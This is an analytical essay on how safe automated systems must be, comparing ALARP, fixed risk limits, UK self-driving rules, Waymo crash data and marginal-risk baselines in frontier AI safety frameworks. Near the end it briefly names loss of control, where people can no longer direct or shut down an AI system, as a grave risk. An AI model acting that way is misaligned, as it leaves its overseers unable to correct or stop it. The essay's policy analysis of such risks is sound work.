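
Fraser and Bello y Villarino wrote before lawmakers had agreed on the final text, but much of their argument also applies to a literal reading of "technically feasible". They point out that a developer can always add another safety measure, especially when nobody can predict everything an AI system will do. A duty to do everything possible therefore has no natural end, and developers have to decide when to stop on some other basis.

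In medical device law, that stopping point is the "state of the art". Certifiers accept up-to-date precautions as evidence that a maker has reduced risks as far as possible. The Commission's definition for AI refers to a developed stage of technical capability, which need not include the latest research. This is close to current good practice in the industry. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expect AI developers to look to the largest technology companies, whose practice depends partly on what they are willing to spend. They cite a January 2023 report that Google would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted to keep up with OpenAI.

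Companies and standards committees would therefore still weigh cost, but they would not have to defend their judgement. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that the committees have the legitimacy to make this judgement, because their members are usually technology industry insiders and few know much about human rights.

A duty that truly ignored cost could also increase harm. If the law required the £5 billion fix in the driving example, the company would probably withdraw its cars. Human drivers would take over, and injuries would rise from 60 to 100.

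The best reply is that a company should not decide for itself what safety is worth. It estimates both the cost of a precaution and the harm prevented, and it saves money whenever it resolves a doubt in its own favour. HSE has warned that risk estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten, which gives the company a lot of room to do so. Under a strict duty, the company cannot use a doubtful calculation as an excuse. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that the strict wording has symbolic force and might discourage selfish cost-saving. They also see a strong objection in the fact that engineers would have to make value judgements that even judges find difficult.

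The reply is even stronger for harms that have no accepted price. HSE publishes a monetary value for preventing a death, but none for preventing an algorithm from rejecting job applicants because of their race. Without a value, nobody can calculate whether the cost of correcting the algorithm is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A company might then set the value near zero, which a strict duty would at least prevent.

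Teichmann's account of the "state of the art" also suggests that a strict duty to reduce risk can have a limit. Regulators would not expect a developer to use techniques that do not yet exist, and the acceptable level of risk would fall as techniques improved. Some bias might be tolerable today because nobody knows how to remove it, but unacceptable in a few years if competitors have learned how.

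This gives developers a stopping point, but it does not answer the complaint about hidden costs, because competitors also decide what they can afford. Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggest ALARP as a "third way". Developers would have to resolve uncertainty in favour of safety, and could refuse a safety measure only if it was grossly disproportionate. Regulators would give them guidance, and the people affected would advise them. For physical injuries, this gives supporters of the strict duty most of what they want and requires companies to state their reasons. But whichever words the law uses, somebody still has to decide how much discrimination or other harm to people's rights is acceptable.

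### Limits that no benefit can buy off

Fixed limits, such as HSE's upper limits for the risk of death, do not depend on cost or on how badly humans perform. Minimum endogenous mortality, a rule of German origin described in the European railway standard EN 50126, sets a stricter limit.

The rule starts with the age group least likely to die, which in rich countries is children aged about 5 to 15. The standard puts their death rate at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new transport system must not noticeably increase this rate, so it may add no more than 1 in 100,000 a year to anyone's risk of death, which is 5% of the children's rate.

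The German limit of 1 in 100,000 is ten times stricter than HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. In 2016 the average American had roughly a 1 in 8,700 chance of dying on the road. If automated cars replaced every driver, they would have to be about 11.5 times safer than human drivers to meet the German limit, which means preventing 91% of deaths. That is slightly stricter than the highest safety standard in RAND's study of the harm from waiting to deploy automated cars.

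Some members of the public might want an even stricter limit. A research project called Driverless Futures? told the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission that, in some early research, a sizeable proportion of people wanted self-driving cars to be at least 100 times safer than conventional ones. That would make them about as safe as trains and planes. The project said people expect more safety when their lives depend on someone else.

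A fixed limit makes most sense when refusing permission removes the risk. If a regulator refuses to license a chemical plant, people nearby face no risk of an explosion there. But if it enforces a limit of 1 in 100,000 by refusing to license cars that are 80% safer than human drivers, people still face a 1 in 8,700 chance of dying on the road, instead of about 1 in 43,500. The risk they still face is more than eleven times the limit.

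The limit also depends on what counts as one system. If 20 systems each used their full allowance under the German rule, together they would double a child's risk of death. If each robotaxi company counted as a separate system, five companies in one city would have five allowances. American space regulators faced a similar problem with rocket launches, where they had separate limits of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

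### Numerical limits for frontier AI

The rocket example comes from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which examines whether developers of the most capable AI models should adopt limits of this kind. Such a limit might forbid releasing a model that would raise the annual chance of a successful biological attack by more than a given amount. In 2024 companies mostly used capability thresholds instead. These are levels of ability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, at which a company must add safeguards.

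A limit on risk applies directly to the harm people care about. A model's abilities are only a rough guide to that harm, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. With a common unit, such as expected deaths, a company can also compare biological attacks with cyberattacks and spend its safety budget consistently. And if it sets the limit before it estimates the risk, it can't decide afterwards that whatever estimate it got was acceptable.

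The main difficulty is estimating the risk. US aviation regulators can require that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight-hours because engineers understand aircraft and have decades of data. Developers of frontier AI have few past incidents to study and a poor understanding of why their models fail. They also lack the intelligence that governments hold about possible attackers.

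A limit may also tempt companies to produce low estimates. To prevent this, Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the work among separate assessors. For a biological attack, each could estimate how much a model helps with one stage, such as the idea, obtaining the material, growing it, preparing it or releasing it. No assessor could then easily steer the final result. But small errors multiply when the estimates are combined. If an attacker had a 10% chance of success at each of the five stages, the whole attack would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. If every assessor's estimate were half the true figure, the real chance would be 32 times the combined estimate.

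Even with perfect risk estimates, somebody would have to choose the limit. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, limits in different industries and countries range from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion, according to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite. That 100,000-fold difference is too large to reflect technical disagreement alone. Koessler and colleagues therefore think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limits, though they encourage companies to start experimenting now.

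For now, they want numerical limits to inform decisions without settling them. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, trace the ways a model could cause harm, work out how capable the model could become before the risk exceeded the limit, and set its capability threshold at that level. If the estimates later suggested that the threshold was too lax, the company could still keep it because the model had large benefits or the estimates seemed unreliable. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it again tempts companies to explain away an inconvenient number.

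Behrens and Özcan found in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, whereas AI companies mostly govern themselves. American nuclear operators must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 a year, and that the chance of a large release of radiation is below 1 in a million. Regulators of frontier AI could also set a separate limit for an event that comes before the disaster, such as a failed safeguard, because it is easier to count than a catastrophe that has never happened.

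Some critics want companies to publish numbers, even if only guesses. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviewed the safety frameworks of five AI companies, the latest of them from March 2025. None stated how much residual risk the company would accept or how it would estimate that risk. Outsiders could at least criticise published figures. Collman and colleagues write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expect superintelligent AI to end in disaster, but people who don't share that view could still want the figures.

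They also want companies to halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. This protects less than a fixed limit would, because a company that expects its AI to cure most diseases could justify a very large risk by citing an even larger benefit. The company would also be estimating both the risk and the benefit itself.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers to test high-risk systems against "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, but the Act does not set those thresholds either. For the most capable general-purpose models, it requires measures in proportion to the severity and probability of the risks.

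### A minimum standard and a duty to improve

If outperforming humans is too weak a standard and reducing risk as far as possible is too strict, a regulator could set human performance as a minimum and require reasonable improvements beyond it. One attempt at this is "a positive risk balance while avoiding unreasonable risks", which Britain's motor industry recommended to the Law Commissions. The phrase comes from ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 technical report on automated driving.

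To show a positive risk balance, a manufacturer compares its cars with accident statistics for similar traffic and situations. Germany's ethics commission had already made such a balance a condition for a licence. The second half of the formula is less clear. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of car electronics, defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable in the circumstances by society's moral standards. A manufacturer could take this to exclude only extreme dangers, or any danger that it could cheaply remove. Only the second interpretation comes close to ALARP.

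The EU's railway safety directive sets out the two duties more plainly. It requires member states to ensure that safety is generally maintained and, "where reasonably practicable", continuously improved. The first duty resembles the French GAMAB rule, and the second resembles ALARP.

The EU also has a common method for assessing significant changes to a railway. For each hazard, the company behind the change can show that the risk is acceptable in one of three ways:

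- follow a recognised code of practice
- compare the new system with a similar one that is already acceptably safe
- estimate the risk and compare it with a criterion, such as at most one failure in a billion operating hours for equipment whose failure could directly kill many people.

A company does not have to pass all three tests for the same hazard. Having a choice is practical for engineers, because a code of practice may cover a familiar signal but not a novel one. But the same choice would be a poor way to combine the better-than-human bar with ALARP, because a robotaxi company would choose the bar, and nobody could then require it to make the cheap fix. A combined standard protects people from both problems only if the company has to meet both parts.

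### When do the two tests conflict?

The developer Five AI told the Law Commissions that a blend of tests would be "impracticable". A developer needs to know what it is aiming for and what evidence to collect. If a system passed one test and failed another, the regulator would not know what to decide, and inconsistent decisions could make people lose trust in the system.

Other respondents, including the law firm Pinsent Masons, supported combining tests because safety has many aspects. HORIBA MIRA described how engineers could use one test to compare a car's response to each incident with a competent driver's, and then another to compare its overall success rate with the average motorist's.

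Five AI's objection is good if the regulator has not decided what happens when a system fails each test. In the driving example, a system that causes 60 injuries a year, ten of which a cheap fix would prevent, passes the better-than-human test but fails ALARP. If failing either test meant a ban, the regulator would have to bring back the human drivers until the fix was ready, and there would be 100 injuries a year instead of 60.

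The regulator can avoid this by attaching different consequences to the two failures. It keeps a system off the road if the system is more dangerous than humans, but if the system is safer than humans and the company has not made a reasonable fix, the system can keep running while the company makes the fix by a deadline. Koessler and colleagues propose something similar for AI models, where exceeding a risk threshold could trigger further tests or a report to the regulator instead of an automatic ban.

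The regulator might also restrict the cars in the meantime. Suppose the fault causes its ten injuries on one type of road, and all other injuries are spread evenly over the miles driven. Whether human drivers should take over on that type of road depends on how much of the driving happens there.

| Who drives until the fix is ready | Injuries a year if the affected roads carry 10% of miles | Injuries a year if they carry 25% of miles |
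|---|---|---|
| Automated cars everywhere | 60 | 60 |
| Humans on the affected roads only | 55 | 62.5 |
| Humans everywhere | 100 | 100 |

In the first case, the automated cars would cause 15 injuries on the affected roads and human drivers would cause ten, so the restriction helps. In the second, the cars would cause 22.5 and human drivers 25, so the restriction does harm. The comparison with humans helps the regulator decide what to do today, and ALARP determines what the company has to fix. The two tests do not conflict here as long as the regulator compares the cars with human drivers on the affected roads.

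A conflict remains if a fix that ALARP requires would violate the minimum standard for some group. Suppose a change to the way a car brakes would prevent ten injuries to pedestrians but cause three to motorcyclists behind the car. The change would prevent seven injuries overall, so ALARP would require it if it were cheap enough. But if the minimum standard also forbids making any group less safe than it is among human drivers, the three extra injuries could make the car fail. The regulator has to choose between fewer total injuries and protection for each group, and it should publish its choice before companies design their cars.

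Two minimum standards can also conflict. Cars that are 80% safer than human drivers pass the better-than-human test but fail the German railway limit, and there may be no reasonable way to close the gap. A regulator that adopted both standards would have to ban cars that could prevent four-fifths of road deaths. For automated driving, a fixed limit therefore works better as a long-term target than as a condition for a licence.

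Five AI's advice suggests that it did not oppose having more than one duty. It recommended that the Law Commissions look at European railways, whose operators must have a safety management system that monitors performance and makes continuous improvements. A developer under such a scheme would know that it had to meet the minimum standard to get onto the road and make reasonable improvements to stay there.

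## Which human, doing what, and how we would know

An automated car can be safer than human drivers by one comparison and more dangerous by another. The average for human drivers includes those who are drunk, drowsy, distracted or disqualified. Careful and competent drivers, as the Law Commissions point out, cause very few accidents. A regulator that adopts a better-than-human standard therefore has to choose which drivers to compare the car with, on which roads, and which harms to count.

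The figures below are invented. They compare five kinds of human driver with the automated system from the earlier example, with and without its cheap fix, over the same distance on the same roads.

| Human comparator | Injuries | System without the fix (60) | System with the fix (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 100 | Passes | Passes |
| Average driver who is legally fit to drive | 75 | Passes | Passes |
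| Careful and competent driver | 55 | Fails | Passes |
| Careful driver with the best driver assistance | 40 | Fails | Fails |
| Professional driver | 30 | Fails | Fails |

The Law Commissions suggested the second comparator as one possibility. Under it, a regulator would leave out all deaths and injuries caused by drivers who were unlicensed, disqualified, drugged or over the alcohol limit, but would still count those caused by tired or distracted drivers.

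According to the Law Commissions' analysis of responses, Thatcham Research proposed the fourth, and the insurers Zurich and AXA UK supported it. It suits someone buying a new car, who can choose between an automated one and one with automatic braking and lane-keeping. It would become stricter as driver assistance improved.

When a machine replaces a professional, the natural comparison is with a professional. A council officer from Oxfordshire, responding in a personal capacity, wanted automated vehicles compared with public transport, because passengers in both trust someone else with their safety. This is a demanding test for a driverless bus, since buses are much safer than cars.

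A comparison can also mislead if the system and the humans drive on different roads. Suppose human drivers cause 100 injuries over some distance on all roads, but only 20 over the same distance on motorways. A system that drives only on motorways and causes 40 injuries over that distance looks 60% safer than humans, but it is twice as dangerous as the drivers it replaces. Countries differ too. The Law Commissions note that death rates in some American states and EU countries are more than four times Britain's. A car that halved the death rate in such a place would still have more than twice the British rate, although it might do better on British roads.

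### How 89 respondents divided

None of the Law Commissions' three standards won a majority.

| Standard | Support | Argument for it | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver | 24 (27%) | It brings the benefits sooner, and regulators can measure it | A few bad drivers cause most of the harm |
| As safe as a careful and competent driver | 22 (25%) | The public would not accept less | It is hard to define |
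| As safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault | 5 (6%) | It is easier to quantify than careful driving | Many drivers go a long time without causing an accident |
| None of these | 38 (43%) | Respondents wanted variations, a mixture or a different approach | |

BLM Law objected to using the average driver as the benchmark. If ten drivers cause 100 injuries in total, with one causing 55 and the other nine causing five each, the average is ten. A car that causes nine injuries is 10% better than that average but 80% more dangerous than each of those nine drivers.

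The insurer Direct Line reasoned that because people attribute 94% of serious crashes to human error, only 6% of the drivers involved were careful and competent. This exaggerates the difference between careful drivers and the rest, because a crash can involve both a careless driver and a careful one, and even careful drivers sometimes make mistakes. The 94% figure also does not give a crash rate for careful drivers, because it does not account for how far they drive.

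The third standard has a similar weakness. Mobileye estimates one accident in 50,000 hours of driving. At that rate, someone who drives for an hour a day would have an accident about every 137 years, so a clean record may show only that a driver has been lucky. A car that never causes a crash could also be bad at avoiding crashes caused by other people's mistakes.

Some of the 38 who chose none of the options rejected any comparison with humans. Wayve, a British developer of driving software, thought it more important to show that its system was "doing the right thing". The Institute of Highway Engineers accepted the comparison but wanted at least 75% fewer casualties per kilometre on the same kinds of road. The system in the table would not meet that standard with or without the fix.

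The Law Commissions concluded that the choice was political and that ministers should make it. On a related question, 59 of 82 respondents agreed that the Secretary of State for Transport should decide whether a vehicle is safe enough, with advice from a specialist regulator. The Commissions recommended that the minister publish a measurable standard that includes a comparison with the harm human drivers cause in Great Britain.

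### What Parliament chose

The previous government proposed holding self-driving vehicles to the standard of a competent and careful driver. When it consulted on this, 56% of respondents agreed and 39% did not, according to the Department for Transport's June 2026 consultation.

Parliament adopted that comparator in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Before a vehicle can drive itself on British roads, the Secretary of State must be satisfied that it can do so safely and legally. The minister must also publish a statement of safety principles, framed to secure two results:

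- Authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.
- Roads in Great Britain will be safer than they would have been without these vehicles.

A system can meet one of these aims and miss the other. In the table, the system without the fix causes 60 injuries and careful drivers cause 55, so it would miss the first aim, but it would still make the roads safer if it replaced average drivers. A car that causes 50 would meet the first aim but could miss the second if most of its passengers would otherwise have taken the bus. The second aim accounts for what people would otherwise have done, so it is closer to what matters for casualties but harder to test before launch.

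### Why the draft principles say "equivalent to"

The Act allowed ministers to set a standard higher than careful and competent driving. In the draft principles it published on 17 June 2026, the Department for Transport chose "equivalent to" that level and described this as a minimum.

The department's first reason for not setting a higher standard was that nobody had defined one. When it asked for evidence in 2025, many of the behaviours that respondents associated with a better-than-careful driver were ones they also associated with a careful driver. The department also wanted to match a United Nations regulation on automated driving, which requires these systems to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". It thought extra British requirements would delay the introduction of cars that could save lives.

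Some respondents thought matching human drivers was an unambitious standard, given what the machines can do. The department's argument about delay is similar to RAND's, and neither gives companies a reason to stop improving their cars after launch.

The draft contains little that resembles ALARP. The closest is the sixth principle, under which vehicles should improve road safety for all, including by "seeking to minimise risk" to their occupants and other road users. This principle gives no test for when a company has done enough. The department considered a principle on learning from incidents and improving, but left that to other parts of the regulatory scheme, such as the conditions attached to a vehicle's authorisation.

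The sixth principle also gives vulnerable groups less protection than the Law Commissions wanted. It rules out only a "disproportionate increase" in risk to any group, so a small increase for motorcyclists might be acceptable if everyone else became much safer. Elsewhere in the consultation, the department writes that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group, which is stricter than the draft principle.

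### Testing how the car drives

Most of the ten draft principles describe behaviour. Vehicles should obey traffic law, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably, and interact safely with other road users and the emergency services. An examiner can test these things in simulation, on a track or on the road before the vehicle has built up a crash record.

Britain's driving-test agency and vehicle certification agency have adapted the framework that examiners use for human learners. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering comparing automated lane-keeping systems with a stricter human model, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

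The department expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers. That is plausible for ordinary driving, but machines can fail in ways that a driving test for humans is not designed to find. Pinsent Masons warned the Law Commissions that automated vehicles may make mistakes "entirely different to those made by careful and competent drivers". A learner who stops correctly for one school bus will probably stop for the next, but Waymo's recalls show that a car can drive well in most situations yet repeat a specific fault. A regulator therefore needs evidence about the software and how its developer tested it, as well as a good test drive. The UN regulation requires some of this evidence, including a safety case and an assessment of the manufacturer's test methods.

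### Why the draft has no numerical target

Respondents had suggested requiring that vehicles have a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or that they drive about as safely as the safest few per cent of drivers. The department rejected both for now. British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term, and crash figures arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise a new vehicle.

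It also doubted the figures on human drivers, because safety varies between types of road, local data can be sparse, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. According to the department's summary of responses to its 2025 call for evidence, respondents added that these statistics do not isolate the conditions in which a particular automated vehicle operates. Some proposed checking for good engineering before launch and comparing the vehicle with human drivers later, when there is more data.

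These are good reasons not to make a numerical standard a condition of authorisation, but they are weaker reasons for having none after authorisation, when the Secretary of State must report each year on how safely the vehicles perform. The Law Commissions wanted a measurable standard mainly for this stage, so that a regulator could suspend vehicles that consistently failed it. Without one, ministers and companies could disagree about whether a year's disappointing results amount to failure.

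The tenth draft principle does at least require that the data for any comparison come from comparable places and circumstances, and that they sufficiently represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". That would prevent a company from relying on an average that includes drunk drivers.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Burges Salmon. The industry group ITS UK called the draft a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). In the Law Commissions' earlier consultation, it had preferred the standard based on at-fault accidents because it thought courts would have to work out what a careful driver would achieve.

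*IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that the principles were still a draft in late November, when MPs debated driverless vehicles. The Institute of the Motor Industry objected that they set no requirements for the people who repair the vehicles and recalibrate their sensors. The transport minister, Simon Lightwood, said in *Driverless Vehicles* (2025) that Parliament must approve the final version.

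The UN regulation has moved faster. It was adopted on 24 June 2026 and created the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The Department for Transport had expected it to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

The department cites peer-reviewed research by Waymo covering 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January 2025. Waymo found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers did. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists, with the same 82% reduction for motorcyclists.

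A newer Waymo analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026. If human drivers would have caused 100 injuries, a reduction of that size would leave 18, fewer than for any comparator in the invented table. Whether the benchmark is an average driver or a careful one therefore matters much less than it would for a car that is 10% or 20% safer.

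The results depend on how researchers build the human benchmark. It should cover streets like those the robotaxi drives on and count the same kinds of crash. A robotaxi's sensors may record a minor bump that two human drivers would never report to the police, which makes the robotaxi look worse. If the benchmark includes dangerous rural roads where the robotaxi never goes, it makes the robotaxi look better than it is.

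Insurance claims are another measure. The department describes research covering 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than among the overall driving population. Claims data avoids some of the problems with police records, but the researchers used data that Waymo provided, and they compared Waymo with drivers in general, including bad ones. One operator has compared its system with an ideal human who never gets tired or distracted, and the department thinks this ideal may resemble a careful and competent driver under some definitions.

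The IIHS study's smaller figure of 68% covers all crashes, not just those with injuries. The department cautions that Waymo is one operator, and that its American results may not apply to other companies or to Britain. A British regulator therefore could not assume that a rival's driverless car was as safe as Waymo's.

A large percentage reduction can also rest on a small number of crashes. Suppose human drivers would have had 20 serious-injury crashes over some distance and the automated cars had three, a reduction of 85%. Chance could easily have made that three a one or a six. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 56% to 97%. Even a 56% reduction would make the cars safer than the average driver, though they might not be safer than a careful one.

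### Why rare harms take hundreds of millions of miles

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. American roads see about one for every 74 million miles. If a fleet is exactly as dangerous as the average driver, and deaths occur independently of one another, the chance that it drives *m* miles without a death is:

**e^(−m ÷ 74 million)**

The chance of a clean record through luck alone is 37% after 74 million miles, the average distance between deaths, so a clean record at that point is weak evidence. The chance falls to 14% after 148 million miles and to 5% after about 222 million. Researchers commonly treat 5% as the point at which luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

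The same rule of three gives the distance needed for other claims. The last column is based on a fleet that drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in October 2025.

| Claim | Miles needed with no such event | Time at two million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer accidents than the average driver | 4.5 million | 2 weeks |
| Fewer deaths than the average driver | 222 million | 2 years |
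| Ten times fewer deaths | 2.2 billion | 21 years |
| A hundred times fewer deaths | 22 billion | 213 years |

The first row uses Mobileye's estimate and assumes an average speed of 30 miles an hour.

These are the shortest possible distances. A single death raises the requirement in the second row from 222 million miles to about 351 million. A car only 20% safer than the average driver would probably cause a death within the first 222 million miles, because it would average 2.4 deaths over that distance.

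Measuring a death rate to within 20% takes far more driving. The random variation in a count is roughly its square root, so researchers need about 96 deaths for a 95% margin of error of 20%. At one death per 74 million miles, that means about 7.1 billion miles. The Law Commissions cite a RAND estimate of 8.8 billion miles for a margin of this size, which fits a slightly lower death rate.

Average human drivers would cause about 3.6 deaths over Waymo's 270 million miles. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo car, the record would only just show that the cars were less deadly than the average driver, since cars that were equally deadly would still have a 3% chance of causing no deaths. Careful drivers, on the table's figures, would cause about two deaths, and cars as deadly as those drivers would have a 13% chance of causing none. A record with no deaths could therefore be enough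 to show that the cars were less deadly than average drivers, but not that they were less deadly than careful ones. City streets may also have fewer deaths per mile than American roads as a whole, which would make even the comparison with average drivers less certain.

The calculation also assumes that the fleet's risk stays the same, although developers keep changing the software. Researchers can partly make up for the small number of deaths by counting injuries, near misses and traffic violations, but these counts are useful only if they rise and fall with deaths. A car might have very few minor collisions and still have a rare fault that kills people.

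### How much safer do people want machines to be?

Estimates of what the public wants vary widely. Driverless Futures? reported that many people wanted cars 100 times safer than conventional ones, while Families for Safe Streets asks for ten times. People may also misjudge how dangerous human drivers are. In a survey described in DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 92% of respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. Their average guess was 11,402, less than half the official figure. Someone who believed that guess and wanted machines to halve the harm would expect about 5,700 casualties, which is a reduction of more than 75% from the official figure.

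For its *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), the Department for Transport gave people more information before asking for their views. Its researchers held six workshops with 84 participants in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, separating drivers from non-drivers. Participants questioned an expert, looked at casualty figures and discussed difficult situations on the road.

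| Is "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

Most participants rejected the average driver as too low a standard. They accepted "careful and competent" once they understood that it was higher, and a graph that presented it as the "golden standard" seemed to help. But they disagreed about what it meant. Some thought it should describe the top 5% of drivers, while one thought that half of drivers already met it. The researchers recommended making clear that the term means only the very best drivers. The draft principles compare vehicles with drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, which is probably a much larger group. Some of the 72.6% may therefore have supported a stricter standard than the one the department proposed.

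The participants were not a representative sample, so the percentages show how discussion changed their opinions, not what the public thinks. Participants also tended to assume that a careful driver would have avoided whatever crash they were discussing. Careful drivers do not avoid every crash, so a car could meet the standard and still disappoint the people who endorsed that standard.

When asked which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 participants chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world casualty figures, and only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. Many distrusted information directly from the companies. A favourable comparison with humans may therefore reassure people less than an independent check.

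### When the alternative is a doctor, a web search or nothing

In medicine, the machine's competitor may not be a professional at all. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at night might otherwise have called a doctor, searched the web or gone back to bed. Suppose that 100 people with an emergency each have one source of advice, with these invented results:

| Source of advice | Emergencies missed |
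|---|---|
| Doctor | 5 |
| Chatbot | 20 |
| Web search | 40 |
| None | 60 |

The chatbot is four times as dangerous as the doctor and half as dangerous as the web search. Whether it does good overall depends on what its users would have done without it. If every user would otherwise have seen a doctor or searched the web, the chatbot reduces missed emergencies as long as fewer than about 57% would have seen the doctor.

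Suppose 50 of the 100 people can reach a doctor and 50 cannot. Without the chatbot, they would miss 22.5 emergencies on average. If everyone switches to the chatbot, they miss 20, so it passes a better-than-baseline test. But if the developer refers those who can reach a doctor to one, and the chatbot advises only the rest, they miss 12.5. The better-than-baseline test would not require that referral, but ALARP would, unless its cost were grossly disproportionate to the 7.5 additional emergencies it would catch.

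To establish the baseline, a regulator could randomly offer the chatbot to some people, leave others to do whatever they normally do, and compare what happens to each group. The chatbot's score on a medical exam would not provide that baseline. The people in the trial would have to describe their own symptoms, because a patient may leave out the detail that matters. The regulator would also have to count false alarms, because a chatbot could avoid missing any emergencies by sending everyone to hospital.

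## When the baseline is another AI model

A robotaxi replaces a driver, so a regulator can ask whether it causes fewer injuries than the driver would have. That question has no clear meaning for a general-purpose AI model, because no human does everything the model does. The same model may help a student with chemistry, write software for a bank and answer a terrorist's questions.

The gravest risks of an AI model differ from the mistakes of a human worker. One is misuse, where somebody deliberately uses the model to make a weapon or attack computer networks. A car that outperforms human drivers causes fewer crashes, but a model gives an attacker more help if it outperforms human experts on pathogens. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats a model's ability to stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists in such weapons as a reason to extend the model's safeguards.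 Another risk is loss of control, where people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down. Human workers have no record of causing this, so there is no human baseline to compare a model with.

Developers look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than total risk, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. For instance, a company can test whether people complete a dangerous task more often with its model than without it.

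### Four possible baselines

Suppose a company asks groups of 100 novices to carry out a simulated step in making a biological weapon, and 15 succeed in the group using its new model. The other figures, also invented, show how much the result depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Novices who succeed at baseline | Successes the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 13 |
| The best AI models of 2023 | 4 | 11 |
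| The company's previous model | 12 | 3 |
| A competitor's model | 14 | 1 |

Each row is accurate, but a reader who saw only the last one would think the model almost harmless. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates two kinds of comparison. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper's review of developers' safety policies found that companies did not consistently specify which kind they were using.

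### Why six companies mention their competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models:

- OpenAI and Anthropic might lower their own safeguards if a rival reached the same dangerous level of ability without equivalent ones.
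- Google DeepMind might relax the security that protects a model from theft if similar public models had weaker security.
- Meta counted a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophe would not happen "without this particular model".
- Microsoft and Amazon measured what a model added to tools that people could already get. Microsoft expressly included models that anyone can download.

OpenAI attached the most conditions. To lower its own safeguards, it would have to confirm rigorously that the rival had done this, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even so, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

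OpenAI and Anthropic defend these clauses by arguing that strong safeguards on one model may prevent little harm if an equally capable model lacks them. An attacker turned away by one company can use the other's model.

A company's safety standard can fall if the company is allowed to follow its weakest competitor, whereas the standard for railways tends to rise under the French GAMAB rule. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

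### What a company would have to establish

A company needs to know that a rival's model is as dangerous as its own before it uses that as a reason to lower its safeguards. Judging how dangerous a model is can be difficult even for the company that built it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied a stricter set of safeguards because it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. To assess a rival's model, a company might have to rely on published test results, which are often incomplete, hard to compare or flattering to the model.

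The company also has to show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Rivals keep some safeguards secret, and someone who only uses the model may not notice the ones its developer applied before release. Two companies can also get equally good protection from different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, which makes a fair comparison unlikely.

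A company can benefit from mistakes at either stage, because overestimating the rival's abilities or underestimating the rival's safeguards lets it spend less on its own safeguards. Developers could reduce the problem by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but a company planning to weaken its safeguards would still decide for itself whether the comparison justified doing so.

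Finally, the company has to show that the total risk would stay about the same. For misuse, this depends on what attackers would do. Suppose ten people a year try to get help with a weapon from a well-known model, and its safeguards stop them all. If all ten would then find an unguarded rival model and get the same help, the safeguards achieve nothing. But if four have never heard of the rival, or can't run it on their computers, removing the safeguards would let four more people get help. Attackers might also combine two unguarded models with different strengths and do more damage than they could with either alone.

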